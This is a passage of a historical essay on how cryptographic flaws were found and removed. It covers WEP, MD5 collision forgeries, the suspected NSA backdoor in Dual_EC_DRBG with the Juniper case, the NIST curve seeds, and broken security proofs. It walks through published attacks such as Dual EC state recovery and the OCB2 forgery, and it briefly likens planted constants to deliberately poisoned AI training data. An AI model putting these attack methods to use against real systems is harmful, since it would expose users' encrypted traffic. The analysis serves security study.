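RC4 was a trade secret until someone posted it to internet newsgroups in 1994. The designers wrote in their proposal that year that the "Internet security community" had since found it reasonably secure. In May 1995, Bagby (1995) told the committee in *Presentation Material for the RC4* that the cipher had "withstood cryptographic test of time", although outsiders had only been able to study it since the previous year. These assurances were about RC4 itself, but WEP's flaws came from how its designers used the cipher.

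At least one employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, took part in the committee's work. A 1995 IEEE document list credits Leon Scaldeferri of the NSA with proposed changes to align the draft with another IEEE security standard. Minutes by Fischer (1995) record that a "Leon S.", presumably the same man, summarised WEP for the committee that January. But aligning the draft with another standard is different from looking for attacks on its encryption.

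After newspapers reported WEP's flaws in February 2001, Stuart Kerry, the committee's chair, insisted in an email that it had developed WEP through a "completely open process". Slashdot reproduced the email in *Chair of IEEE 802.11 Responds to WEP Security Flaws* (2001). eWeek's *Holes in Wireless Nets* (2001) replied that there had been no public review before WEP became a standard. Both claims could be true, since anyone could join the committee but few cryptographers did. Borisov and colleagues noted that a copy of the standard cost hundreds of dollars, and they thanked two people for helping them get access to it. Cryptographers also had little to gain from volunteering, because finding a flaw in a draft earns far less credit than breaking a standard built into millions of devices.

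Once cryptographers looked, they found the flaws quickly. Dan Simon, Bernard Aboba and Tim Moore described some of the weaknesses to the committee in March 2000. That October, Jesse Walker showed that the short IV made WEP unsafe at any key length. Borisov and colleagues followed with their attacks in January 2001, and Nobel (2001), in *Wireless LAN Holes*, reported that they had succeeded "within one day of trying". Rescorla (2001) asked on a cryptography mailing list what was new, writing that the short IV had been old news by early December and that the checksum problem was "pretty obvious" to anyone who knew how WEP worked. Borisov and colleagues thought cryptographers would almost surely have removed many of the flaws if they had examined WEP before its adoption.

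Hardly anyone competent was looking for flaws in WEP during most of the time before they were discovered, so the delay is little evidence of how often experts miss flaws in designs they have studied.

The key-recovery attack is different, because experts had been studying RC4. In September 1995, *Weak Keys in RC4* (Roos, 1995) described a weakness affecting at least one key in 256. Fluhrer and colleagues credit a message David Wagner wrote that month with the simplest case of their attack. So the main idea was public two years before IEEE adopted WEP. Wagner also co-wrote *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, published in July 2001, which called attacking RC4 directly "probably hopeless". Within weeks, Stubblefield and colleagues had used such an attack to recover a key. Apparently even Wagner, who had published the central idea and then studied WEP closely, had not connected the two.

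### WEP after the break

In his February 2001 reply, Kerry called the published attacks "not simple to mount" and maintained that WEP was still an effective deterrent, even against sophisticated, well-funded hackers. The key-recovery attack made that position untenable by August, but most manufacturers were reluctant to replace WEP. Fisher (2001), in *WLAN Security in Neutral*, attributed their reluctance to brisk sales and the cost of re-engineering products. Much of the existing equipment had WEP built into its hardware.

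The committee therefore worked on both a patch and a replacement. In March 2001, eWeek's *WEP Remains Vulnerable* predicted that the standard would probably not include stronger encryption until the following year. According to InternetNews' *Examining Alternatives to Patching WEP*, in January 2002 the committee approved a fix that gives each packet its own key. The full replacement, for which researchers later published a security proof, took until 2004. IEEE deprecated WEP that year, as the encyclopedia article *Wired Equivalent Privacy* records.

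WEP stayed in use on existing networks after it was deprecated. Bittau (2005), in *The Fragmentation Attack in Practice*, described it as "still widely used" and showed how to send arbitrary data on a WEP network after overhearing a single packet. In 2007 Erik Tews, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Andrei Pyshkin showed that an attacker could collect and process about 40,000 packets in less than a minute, enough for a 50% chance of recovering a 104-bit key.

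TJX, the American retailer that owns T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, was among the companies still using WEP in July 2005, four years after the key-recovery attack. That month thieves got into its network, apparently through its stores' Wi-Fi. By the time TJX announced the breach in January 2007, they had taken data on at least 45.7 million payment cards, and banks that sued the company put the number at about 94 million. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that TJX had taken too long to move to stronger encryption. The payment card industry did not ban WEP from all systems that handle card data until June 2010.

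### MD5 and the cost of a collision

An MD5 hash is 128 bits long. There are more possible messages than hashes, so collisions must exist, and the simplest way to find one is to hash messages until two hashes match. By the same birthday calculation as for WEP, but with 2^128 possible values instead of 2^24, this takes about 2^64 hashes, or 2 × 10^19. That was already a thin security margin in the 1990s. Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener estimated in 1994 that a $10 million machine could find an MD5 collision in 24 days. Cryptanalysts, the cryptographers who specialise in attacks, wanted to find one with far less work.

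MD5 processes a message in 512-bit blocks and maintains a 128-bit running state. The state starts at a fixed value given in the specification. The compression function then mixes each block into the state, and the final state is the hash. If two messages of equal length reach the same state, they will still collide after someone appends the same text to both, a property that forgers later relied on.

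The first warning came in 1993, when Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a way to make a single message block produce the same output from two different starting states. This didn't give them a collision in MD5, because MD5 always starts from the same state. But the usual argument that MD5 resists collisions assumes that its compression function resists them too, and they had shown that in one sense it doesn't.

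Hans Dobbertin came closer to an MD5 collision in 1996, when he found two different blocks that produced the same output from the same starting state. The search took about ten hours on an ordinary Pentium PC. He had chosen the starting state himself, so this still wasn't a collision in MD5 as people used it. Dobbertin wrote that his attack did not yet threaten practical applications but came rather close, and he advised against using MD5 in new signature schemes. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that Rivest had co-founded, gave similar advice that year.

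In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented collisions in the full MD5, from its real starting state. Finding the first pair of blocks took about an hour on an IBM supercomputer, and finding the second pair, which completed the collision, took at most a few minutes. They later estimated that the attack took about 2^39 MD5 operations; the generic attack needs some 33 million times as many. By 2006 Vlastimil Klima could find a collision in about a minute on a laptop. In 2009 Marc Stevens and colleagues reduced the work to about 2^16 operations, which takes a fraction of a second.

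For a while MD5 could still be plausibly defended, because Wang's colliding messages had the same beginning and differed only in a few bits of random-looking data, and it was not obvious what a criminal could do with them. In 2007 Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed the need for a shared beginning. Their chosen-prefix collision attack takes any two texts, such as documents naming different people, and finds extra blocks that give them the same hash.

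### The forged certificate authority of 2008

Browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, which states the site's name and public key and is signed by a certificate authority. An authority can also sign a certificate that lets somebody else issue certificates. Anyone who forges one of those can impersonate any secure website. In December 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Stevens and five colleagues announced that they had forged such a certificate.

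Researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was an ordinary certificate for a website they owned, and the other made them a certificate authority. They bought the ordinary one from RapidSSL, a commercial certificate authority that still signed with MD5. Because RapidSSL signed only the hash, its signature was also valid for the second certificate, and the researchers copied it there.

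RapidSSL filled in the serial number and the time of issue, so the team had to predict both before computing the collision. RapidSSL numbered its certificates in sequence and took a predictable six seconds to issue each one. The team estimated what the serial number would be after a weekend, then computed the collision in less than a day on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, using about 2^49 MD5 operations. Shortly before the predicted time, they bought certificates to bring the counter to the right value. They succeeded on the fourth attempt. They gave the forged authority certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that it would be of little use to anyone who stole it.

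Of about 30,000 website certificates that the team had collected, roughly 9,000 were still signed with MD5, nearly all of them by RapidSSL. The announcement of a working forgery led VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, to stop signing new RapidSSL certificates with MD5 the same day. This was twelve years after Dobbertin's advice and four years after Wang's collisions. Johnson's general reasons for slow replacement, such as the need to work with older products, cannot explain much of that delay, because VeriSign already had a replacement hash function and could switch to it at once.

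### Flame and secret knowledge

Microsoft overlooked one place where it still used MD5. It automatically signed licensing certificates with MD5 for companies that ran a certain kind of Windows server. In May 2012 security researchers announced the discovery of Flame, spying software that had infected computers mostly in the Middle East. Its makers had used a collision to turn one of these certificates into one that could sign software as Microsoft, which let them disguise Flame as an official Windows update. *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

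Stevens examined the forged certificate with a method he calls counter-cryptanalysis. Known collision attacks introduce particular differences between two messages, which then spread through the computation in unusual ways. He could therefore test a single message for signs that it was built to collide with another, without seeing the other. The Flame certificate showed such signs, but the pattern of differences matched no published attack. Flame's makers had designed their own chosen-prefix collision attack, and in 2015 Max Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of how it worked.

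The forged certificate, dated February 2010, proves that someone had done advanced research on MD5 in secret and used the results for about two years before anybody noticed. It doesn't prove that Flame's makers knew MD5 was vulnerable before the public did, because the RapidSSL demonstration had taken place more than a year earlier. They may have started from the published work and developed it in another direction, or had their own attack for years.

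Differential cryptanalysis is better evidence of secret knowledge preceding publication. This general method of attack tracks how a difference between two inputs spreads through a cipher, and Wang's work on MD5 belongs to the same family. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his team had known about it in 1974, while designing DES, which became the US encryption standard. They had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. IBM used this knowledge to strengthen DES, but the NSA could also have used it to attack other people's ciphers, and for about sixteen years outsiders had no way to know.

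### The 2024 attack on RADIUS

RADIUS is a protocol from the 1990s that network devices use to check with a central server whether to admit a user. Internet providers, companies and universities rely on it for Wi-Fi, remote access and router administration. The server replies "accept" or "reject". To prove that the reply is genuine, it attaches an MD5 hash computed from the reply, a random value from the request and, at the end, a secret shared with the device. In July 2024 Sharon Goldberg, Nadia Heninger, Stevens and colleagues published Blast-RADIUS, an attack that turns a rejection into an acceptance.

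The attacker must be able to intercept traffic between the device and the server. He tries to log in with a wrong password and intercepts the device's request, which lets him predict how the server's rejection will begin. He then writes the acceptance he wants the device to receive and computes a chosen-prefix collision between the two. He hides the rejection's collision data in a field of the request that the server has to copy into its answer. The server rejects the login, appends the secret to its answer and computes the hash. Because the rejection and the forged acceptance already collide, they still collide when the secret is appended to both. The attacker can therefore put the server's hash on his acceptance and send it to the device, which admits him even though he never learned the secret or anyone's password.

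Goldberg and colleagues could compute the collision in three to six minutes. Many devices time out after 30 to 60 seconds, so the attack was not yet practical against them. But the team used older hardware and expected a better-equipped attacker could work faster. As an immediate fix, they recommended a keyed checksum on every request and response. RADIUS already included one as an option, and the login method most company Wi-Fi uses required it.

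Slow removal of MD5 only partly explains why RADIUS stayed vulnerable. Collisions had been public for twenty years, but someone still had to discover that they were dangerous in this protocol. The hash in RADIUS covers a secret that the attacker doesn't know, so it looked safe from an attack that requires control over both messages. The specification dates from 1997 and the necessary type of collision from 2007, but no one published a usable attack for another seventeen years. Protocols that still depend on a weak primitive may have other undiscovered flaws.

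### The delays compared

The table counts WEP as withdrawn when IEEE deprecated it. It counts MD5 as withdrawn in 2014, when Microsoft distributed a Windows update to reject MD5 signatures on most website certificates.

| Design and flaw | Published | Flaw made public | Withdrawn | Discovery delay | Removal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEP, repeated keystreams | 1997 | 2000 | 2004 | 3 years | 4 years |
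| WEP, key recovery | 1997 | 2001 | 2004 | 4 years | 3 years |
| MD5, weakness in the compression function | 1992 | 1993 | 2014 | 1 year | 21 years |
| MD5, full collisions | 1992 | 2004 | 2014 | 12 years | 10 years |

WEP is mainly evidence about removal delay, and the table understates that delay, since companies could still use WEP for card payments in 2010. Its discovery delay shows how long a standard can go without competent review. Only the key-recovery attack suggests that experts missed a flaw they could have found.

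MD5 is stronger evidence that flawed designs are slow to be removed than that flaws are slow to be found, especially as RADIUS still depended on it in 2024. The first full collision did take twelve years to find, but experts were not confident in MD5 for all of that time. They published a warning within a year and advised against new uses within four. Anyone who followed their advice in 1996 would have stopped choosing MD5 for new signature schemes eight years before Wang's collisions.

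## Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspected backdoor in a published standard

The NSA probably weakened the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) on purpose, whereas the flaws in WEP and MD5 were honest mistakes. NIST published Dual EC as a standard in June 2006 and did not remove it until 2015, although by August 2007 cryptographers had publicly explained how anyone who had chosen two of its constants could predict its output. Cryptographers call such a weakness a backdoor because it lets whoever planted it defeat the encryption, which stays secure against everyone else.

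### Random numbers from an elliptic curve

Keys and nonces both start as random numbers. A computer collects a little physical randomness, such as variations in its hard disk's timing, and a pseudorandom generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The generator computes each block of output from a secret number called its state, then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can run the same computation and predict all later output. Software sends some of the output openly as nonces and keeps the rest secret as keys, so the generator is secure only if nobody can work out the state from the output.

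Dual EC works on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. Its main version uses a curve called P-256, whose points have 256-bit coordinates. A fixed rule combines any two points into a third. Cryptographers write this as addition, so sP is the sum of s copies of the point P. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from P and sP.

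The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If x(R) is the x-coordinate of a point R and the current state is s, the generator computes:

- output: r = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- next state: s′ = x(sP)

Each block of output is therefore 240 bits, or 30 bytes. To find s from a block, an attacker would have to recover s from sQ, which is a hard problem. This difficulty was the generator's main attraction. The generator was about a hundred times slower than NIST's others, but in 2004 Don Johnson of the security company Entrust told a NIST workshop that it offered "increased assurance".

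However, an attacker doesn't need s. He only needs sP, and he can get it if he knows a number d such that P = dQ. Whoever creates the points can easily arrange this by choosing Q and d and then computing P. Suppose he has captured a 30-byte block that somebody sent as a nonce. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, describe the attack as follows:

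1. He tries every value of the 16 missing bits, which gives him 2^16, or 65,536, possible x-coordinates.
2. He solves the curve's equation for y. About half of the x-coordinates have no solution. The others have two, but both lead to the same result, so he keeps one. This leaves about 2^15 candidates for the point sQ.
3. He multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
4. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state. He computes the output that each candidate state would produce and compares it with the next bytes he has captured, which singles out the right one.

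From then on he can run the generator himself and compute the keys. Someone who sees the same traffic but doesn't know d can't do this, because finding d from P and Q requires solving the same hard problem.

### Warnings before and after the standard

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed the history partly from documents that NIST released under freedom of information law. In 2003 the US delegation to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, objected to a nearly finished standard on random numbers and submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO adopted Dual EC in 2005. Meanwhile a committee of ANSI, the American standards institute, was drafting a similar standard, and NIST briefly put the June 2004 draft online.

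That October John Kelsey, one of the two NIST cryptographers who wrote the agency's version of the standard, asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker needs. Johnson added that Q could have been generated by the same kind of procedure as the curve's standard point, but that the NSA "kyboshed this idea" and barred him from discussing it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

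In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the trapdoor. The application covered ways to use the trapdoor to give law enforcement access to encrypted messages, as well as ways to prevent the trapdoor. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to the ANSI committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but recommended against doing so and did not explain what the creator of P and Q could do.

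Early in 2006 outsiders found a different fault, a noticeable bias in the output. Kristian Gjøsteen demonstrated it in March, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack in May. The obvious remedy was to output far fewer bits from each point. This would also have closed the backdoor, although nobody had yet announced one. If the generator had withheld 128 bits instead of 16, for example, an attacker would have had to try 2^128 values. NIST published the standard in June without making this change.

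The patent application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. The wider cryptographic community heard about the problem in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally inserting a backdoor. In November Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

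In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme costing $250 million a year to make commercial products easier to spy on. *The New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that the leaked documents described the agency as the standard's "sole editor". NIST advised the public in September 2013 to stop using Dual EC, then dropped it from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

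The discovery delay was fourteen months if counted from the published standard to the 2007 talk, or just over three years if counted from the 2004 draft. The removal delay was six years to NIST's warning and almost eight to the final revision. Several reviewers found the flaw independently, at least two of them before NIST published the standard, but the people who could have removed it did not act.

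### Why companies kept using it

Companies needed certification under the FIPS 140-2 standard to sell cryptographic products to the US government. NIST allowed users to create their own P and Q, but certified only products that used the standard points. This rule was already in the 2004 draft, and it ruled out the simplest protection, creating new points, for the companies most likely to use Dual EC.

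Default settings also mattered. RSA Security, which Rivest co-founded, made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default choice. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that most of the remaining customers for its encryption tools were the government and its suppliers, and that the default let RSA meet certification requirements. The two explanations are compatible, since RSA could have had both reasons.

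Cryptographers had not noticed RSA's choice, although RSA had not hidden it. Dual EC was in dozens of commercial libraries, and NIST's public list of certified products showed this. Yet Bernstein and colleagues write that the field regarded Dual EC as dead by the end of 2007. Experts who thought that nobody would choose such a slow and widely criticised generator had little reason to check.

The companies trusted NIST, which trusted the NSA. In an early draft of the section on choosing a generator, Kelsey followed his explanation of Dual EC's security with a note that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked someone who understood the attacks to check his work. In 2014 an advisory committee examined how NIST had come to adopt the generator and found that NIST had lacked enough qualified staff to identify the weaknesses, The Register (2014) reported. The committee recommended that NIST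 continue to seek the NSA's advice only if NIST could assess and reject it. Rivest, who sat on the committee, called NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise the most important thing to review, according to Threatpost.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so ugly and slow, and was content for others to use their own constants. But the certification rule discouraged them from doing so. Bernstein and colleagues found no public comment from the NSA on the rule, the payment or the agency's instruction to Johnson.

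A change that NIST made in March 2007 also helped an attacker. Software can mix additional input, such as the time, into the state before it requests more numbers. In the 2006 version, the new state was x((s ⊕ H)P), where H is a hash of that input. An attacker who had recovered sP could not compute this even if he knew the input. The 2007 version first replaces s with x(sP), which he knows, and only then mixes in H, so he only has to guess the input. The official purpose was to stop someone who stole the current state from working out earlier numbers. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have achieved this without helping the attacker. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the change was meant to help an attacker.

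### Decrypting web traffic

The basic attack assumes that the eavesdropper sees a full block of output, but it was not obvious that real software would reveal one. Checkoway and colleagues therefore tested four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that protects secure websites. Nobody has ever published d for the standard points, so they replaced Q in each library with a point of their own for which they knew d, then tried to decrypt the connections.

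| Library | Dual EC the default? | Consecutive output bytes visible | Longest time to decrypt, on 16 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | 31 to 60 | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 28, from an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | About 30, from the same connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | 32 | About 1 second to 83 minutes or more |

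The differences came from details unrelated to the generator's mathematics. A TLS server sends a 28-byte random value at the start of each connection. In the Java version of BSAFE, the attacker sees only this value and has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16, which takes 65,536 times as much work. The C version first draws a 32-byte session number from the same stream, so the attacker always sees a complete block. OpenSSL mixes in the time, a process number and a counter, so the amount of work depends on how much of this the attacker already knows.

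For every library except OpenSSL, a single attack used at most about a dollar's worth of electricity, and the attacker could run it on traffic recorded long before. If the server used certain kinds of signature, the attacker could also recover its long-term signing key and impersonate the server.

It is less clear how much traffic was exposed. In a scan of about 8 million servers, Checkoway and colleagues found only 386 with the identifying mark that BSAFE for Java leaves. They could not detect the C version of BSAFE, which was the easiest to attack. The certified version of OpenSSL could not run Dual EC at all, because a bug that certification had missed shut the generator down as soon as it started.

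The researchers also found code in BSAFE for Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS that an NSA employee had co-written. Extended Random makes each side send more random data, which reveals more of the generator's output. The code was disabled in the Java version they examined, but *The strange story of "Extended Random"* (Green, 2017) reported that it was enabled in ordinary Canon printers. Green, who had worked on the TLS study, thinks this supports the case for a deliberate backdoor, but concedes that each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation.

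### Juniper and the replaced constant

Juniper Networks adopted Dual EC in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, for ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies use these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections into an internal network. Juniper said in 2013 that it had taken two precautions: it had generated its own Q, and it used the output of Dual EC only to start a second generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers that ScreenOS used.

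Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the second precaution had never worked. ScreenOS was supposed to run X9.31 in a loop that counted from 0 to 31, but the routine that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran. The routine also stored Dual EC's output where ScreenOS read the finished numbers, so ScreenOS used the raw output of Dual EC. In the same release, Juniper had lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes, so the old nonces would have been too short.

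The laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers later read the routine knowing that it probably contained a bug, and they also missed it until their colleague Willem Pinckaers pointed it out. Unlike the trapdoor, this error escaped competent readers, but it was in Juniper's code and not in the published design.

In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Anyone who knew d for the new Q could then decrypt traffic through affected devices. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years before announcing in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting VPN connections from recorded traffic.

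The intruder had changed little more than one constant, because Juniper had already built everything else the attack needed. No test of the output could have revealed the change, since the numbers look equally random whichever Q the generator uses. Juniper first fixed this by restoring its original Q, but it has never explained how it chose that point or shown that nobody knows the matching d. It promised to remove Dual EC after the press covered the researchers' findings.

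### The seeds of the NIST curves

Many people also suspected P-256, the elliptic curve that Dual EC runs on. It is one of several curves that NIST published in 2000 for digital signatures, and it is far more widely used than Dual EC ever was. NIST published each curve with a seed, a number whose hash determines one of the coefficients in the curve's equation. This prevents a designer from choosing a weak curve first and then working back to a seed, but the designer could still try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that nobody else knew about. The NSA had supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from.

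The most popular story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. People tried to guess the phrase for years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had found the real source of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had initialized from the computer's clock.

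Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. It starts drand48 with the clock time for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and takes the output 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd group is the published seed for P-256.

This limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. In the most developed version of the suspicion, Bernstein and Lange described in 2017 how the agency could have aimed for a rare class of weak curves, if such a class exists, by choosing among about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda assumes the agency could have used any second in 1997 and 1998, about 63 million of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after each. That gives about a billion choices, or 2^30, which is about a trillion times fewer than this method needs. The 16 is a generous allowance for the fact that, for unknown reasons, about half of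 the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard. For P-256, the program skips one acceptable seed before it reaches the published one.

A billion choices would still be enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects only one in a billion. But Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a usable weakness that outside cryptographers had missed for more than fifteen years. Valsorda finds this convincing and now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival, which Bernstein designed. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) says the old suspicion was reasonable, given what the NSA had done with Dual EC, but is no longer justified.

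The NSA had supplied unexplained constants for both the generator and the curves, so a reviewer who judged by the source alone would have condemned both. But Shumow and Ferguson could write down a complete attack on Dual EC except for one secret number, which whoever chose the constants could easily have kept, while nobody had identified a class of weak curves that the NSA could have picked from. Reviewers could establish this difference without knowing anyone's motives, by asking who chose each constant, how many alternatives there were and what secret the choice might give that person or agency. The same questions apply to AI training data, which someone can poison on purpose.

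Brown and Vanstone's patent application had already described how to fix Dual EC by deriving Q from the hash of a published string, so that nobody would know d. This works for Q because the author would have to solve the hard problem to learn d, whichever string he picked. It works less well for a curve, because an author who knows of a secret weakness can keep trying strings until one produces a curve that has it. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) found that the difficulty of such sabotage depends on what the public will accept as a justification for a curve, since a saboteur can try fewer curves when the public accepts fewer procedures. The NSA could have answered most of the suspicion about its curves in 2000 by publishing the short program that generated the seeds, but for Dual EC it would have had to replace Q.

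## Security proofs that missed the flaw

Designs with published security proofs have failed, in some cases after experts had trusted the proof for more than a decade. Reviewers can only test a design against attacks they think of, but a proof is meant to cover every attack within a stated adversary model.

### What a reduction establishes

Most security proofs are reductions, which describe a program that would use any successful attacker to solve a hard mathematical problem. An attacker on an encryption scheme may need answers from someone who holds the private key, so the program must imitate that person without having the key. Much of the work in a reduction goes into showing that the attacker couldn't tell the imitation from the real key holder.

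A reduction can mislead because its argument contains a mistake, because its model omits something an attacker can use, or because the problem it assumes is hard is actually easy. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, failed because the problem it relied on was easy. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a fast way to recover its keys in 2022, after it had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) describes a cruder example from the same competition, a scheme called SRTPI whose decryption turned out to be simple linear algebra.

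### OAEP: a gap in the argument

OAEP prepares a message for public-key encryption by mixing it with random bits. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994, and it became the industry standard for encrypting with RSA, the best-known public-key algorithm. People believed that its designers had proved it secure against an attacker who wants to read one encrypted message and can have any other message decrypted, both before and after he sees the one he wants to read.

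To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random value r and uses two hash functions, G and H:

- s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a row of zeros)
- t = H(s) ⊕ r
- encrypted message = f(s, t), where f is a function such as RSA that only the owner of the private key can reverse

The receiver reverses f, recovers r and then x, and rejects the message if the zeros are missing.

The proof treated G and H as random oracles, imaginary functions that return a random output for each new input. An attacker who had not queried G on r would almost never get the zeros right. The program could therefore answer his decryption requests without the private key by searching through his queries.

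Shoup (2001) pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* that the person who encrypted the target had also queried G, and the program has no record of that query. If the attacker changes some message bits in s and adjusts t so that r stays the same, the zeros are still in place and the altered message is valid, even though he never queried G at r. The real receiver would decrypt it and return x with the chosen bits flipped, which reveals x to the attacker. The program could not give this answer, so the original argument covered only an attacker who loses access to decryption once he sees the target.

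With certain functions f, an attacker could make these changes without the private key, and OAEP would be insecure. Shoup could not show that such functions exist, but he described an imaginary setting in which they do. This ruled out any proof of the standard kind, which treats f as a black box.

RSA is not one of those functions. Shoup proved RSA-OAEP secure for one common setting, again with random oracles, and other cryptographers soon extended the result to the other settings. He remarked that the scheme was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The error lasted from 1994 until Shoup circulated his first draft in 2000, but it never put users of RSA-OAEP at risk.

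### OCB2: a condition nobody checked

The error in OCB2's proof hid a practical attack. OCB2 uses a shared-key cipher to encrypt a message and compute a tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect forgeries. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and ISO made it a standard in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed how to forge a message after seeing only one encrypted message.

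Let E stand for the cipher under the secret key. The sender encrypts a nonce to get a secret value L and derives masks 2L, 4L and so on by a fixed doubling operation. Multiplying by 3 means doubling a value and XORing the result with the original, so 3·2L = 4L ⊕ 2L. If n is a block that encodes the length of a full block, the sender encrypts two full blocks M1 and M2 as follows:

- C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1)
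- C2 = M2 ⊕ E(4L ⊕ n)
- tag = E(3·4L ⊕ M1 ⊕ M2)

The first block has a mask on both sides of E, while the last has one only on the inside. Rogaway proved that the two forms are secure together provided that nobody uses the same mask in both. He also proved that OCB2 would be secure if it were built from ideal components. He then combined the two results without establishing that an attacker has to respect the condition. An attacker can violate it by shortening a message, because the first block then becomes the last:

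1. He gets Alice to encrypt a message in which M1 = n and he knows M2. C1 is then 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ n).
2. He sends Bob the single block C1 ⊕ n, with M2 ⊕ C2 as its tag.
3. Bob treats this block as the last one and XORs it with E(2L ⊕ n). The two encrypted terms cancel, which leaves 2L ⊕ n as the message.
4. Bob computes the tag he expects, E(3·2L ⊕ 2L ⊕ n). Since 3·2L = 4L ⊕ 2L, this is E(4L ⊕ n), which equals M2 ⊕ C2. He accepts the forgery.

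The attack always succeeds, whichever block cipher is used, and needs little computation. Masking both the cipher's input and its output for the last block prevents it. The earlier and later versions of the design, OCB1 and OCB3, were not vulnerable.

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, listed six outside analyses of the OCB family, though several concerned other versions or misuse. He noted that Rogaway's paper discussed the faulty step only briefly. Inoue and Minematsu found the gap while rereading the proof for educational purposes. They believed in the design so strongly that they first tried to repair the proof, and found the forgery only after several attempts failed.

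They reported that the attack did not affect OCB2's secrecy. Within about two and a half weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had shown how to decrypt messages as well. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". The flaw had gone undiscovered for fourteen years, but ISO acted soon after it was found and had begun to withdraw OCB2 by 2019.

Errors of this kind can also be found quickly. XOCB, a related design, was presented at a leading conference in 2023. In May of that year, Liénardy (2023) reported trivial forgeries against it and located the mistake in its security proof.

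### KINDI: a false lemma

KINDI, a public-key scheme submitted to NIST in 2017, lets two people agree on a shared key. In most schemes of this type, the receiver decrypts a message, encrypts the result again and checks that it matches what arrived. The check takes extra computation but stops an attacker from learning anything by sending slightly altered messages. KINDI's designers left it out because of a lemma, an intermediate result in their proof, which stated that no two encrypted messages could lead to the same key.

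The lemma is false because small changes to an encrypted message can leave the key unchanged. Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 discovered this during the tests Fluri and colleagues ran in 2026. It submitted altered messages, observed their effect on the decrypted result, and worked out the private key. Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of the flaw.

The lemma stood for more than eight years, but NIST had eliminated KINDI in the first round of its competition, and few people have a reason to check the proof of a design that nobody will use. This delay is therefore weaker evidence about expert review than the delay with OCB2.

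### WPA2: a correct proof about too little

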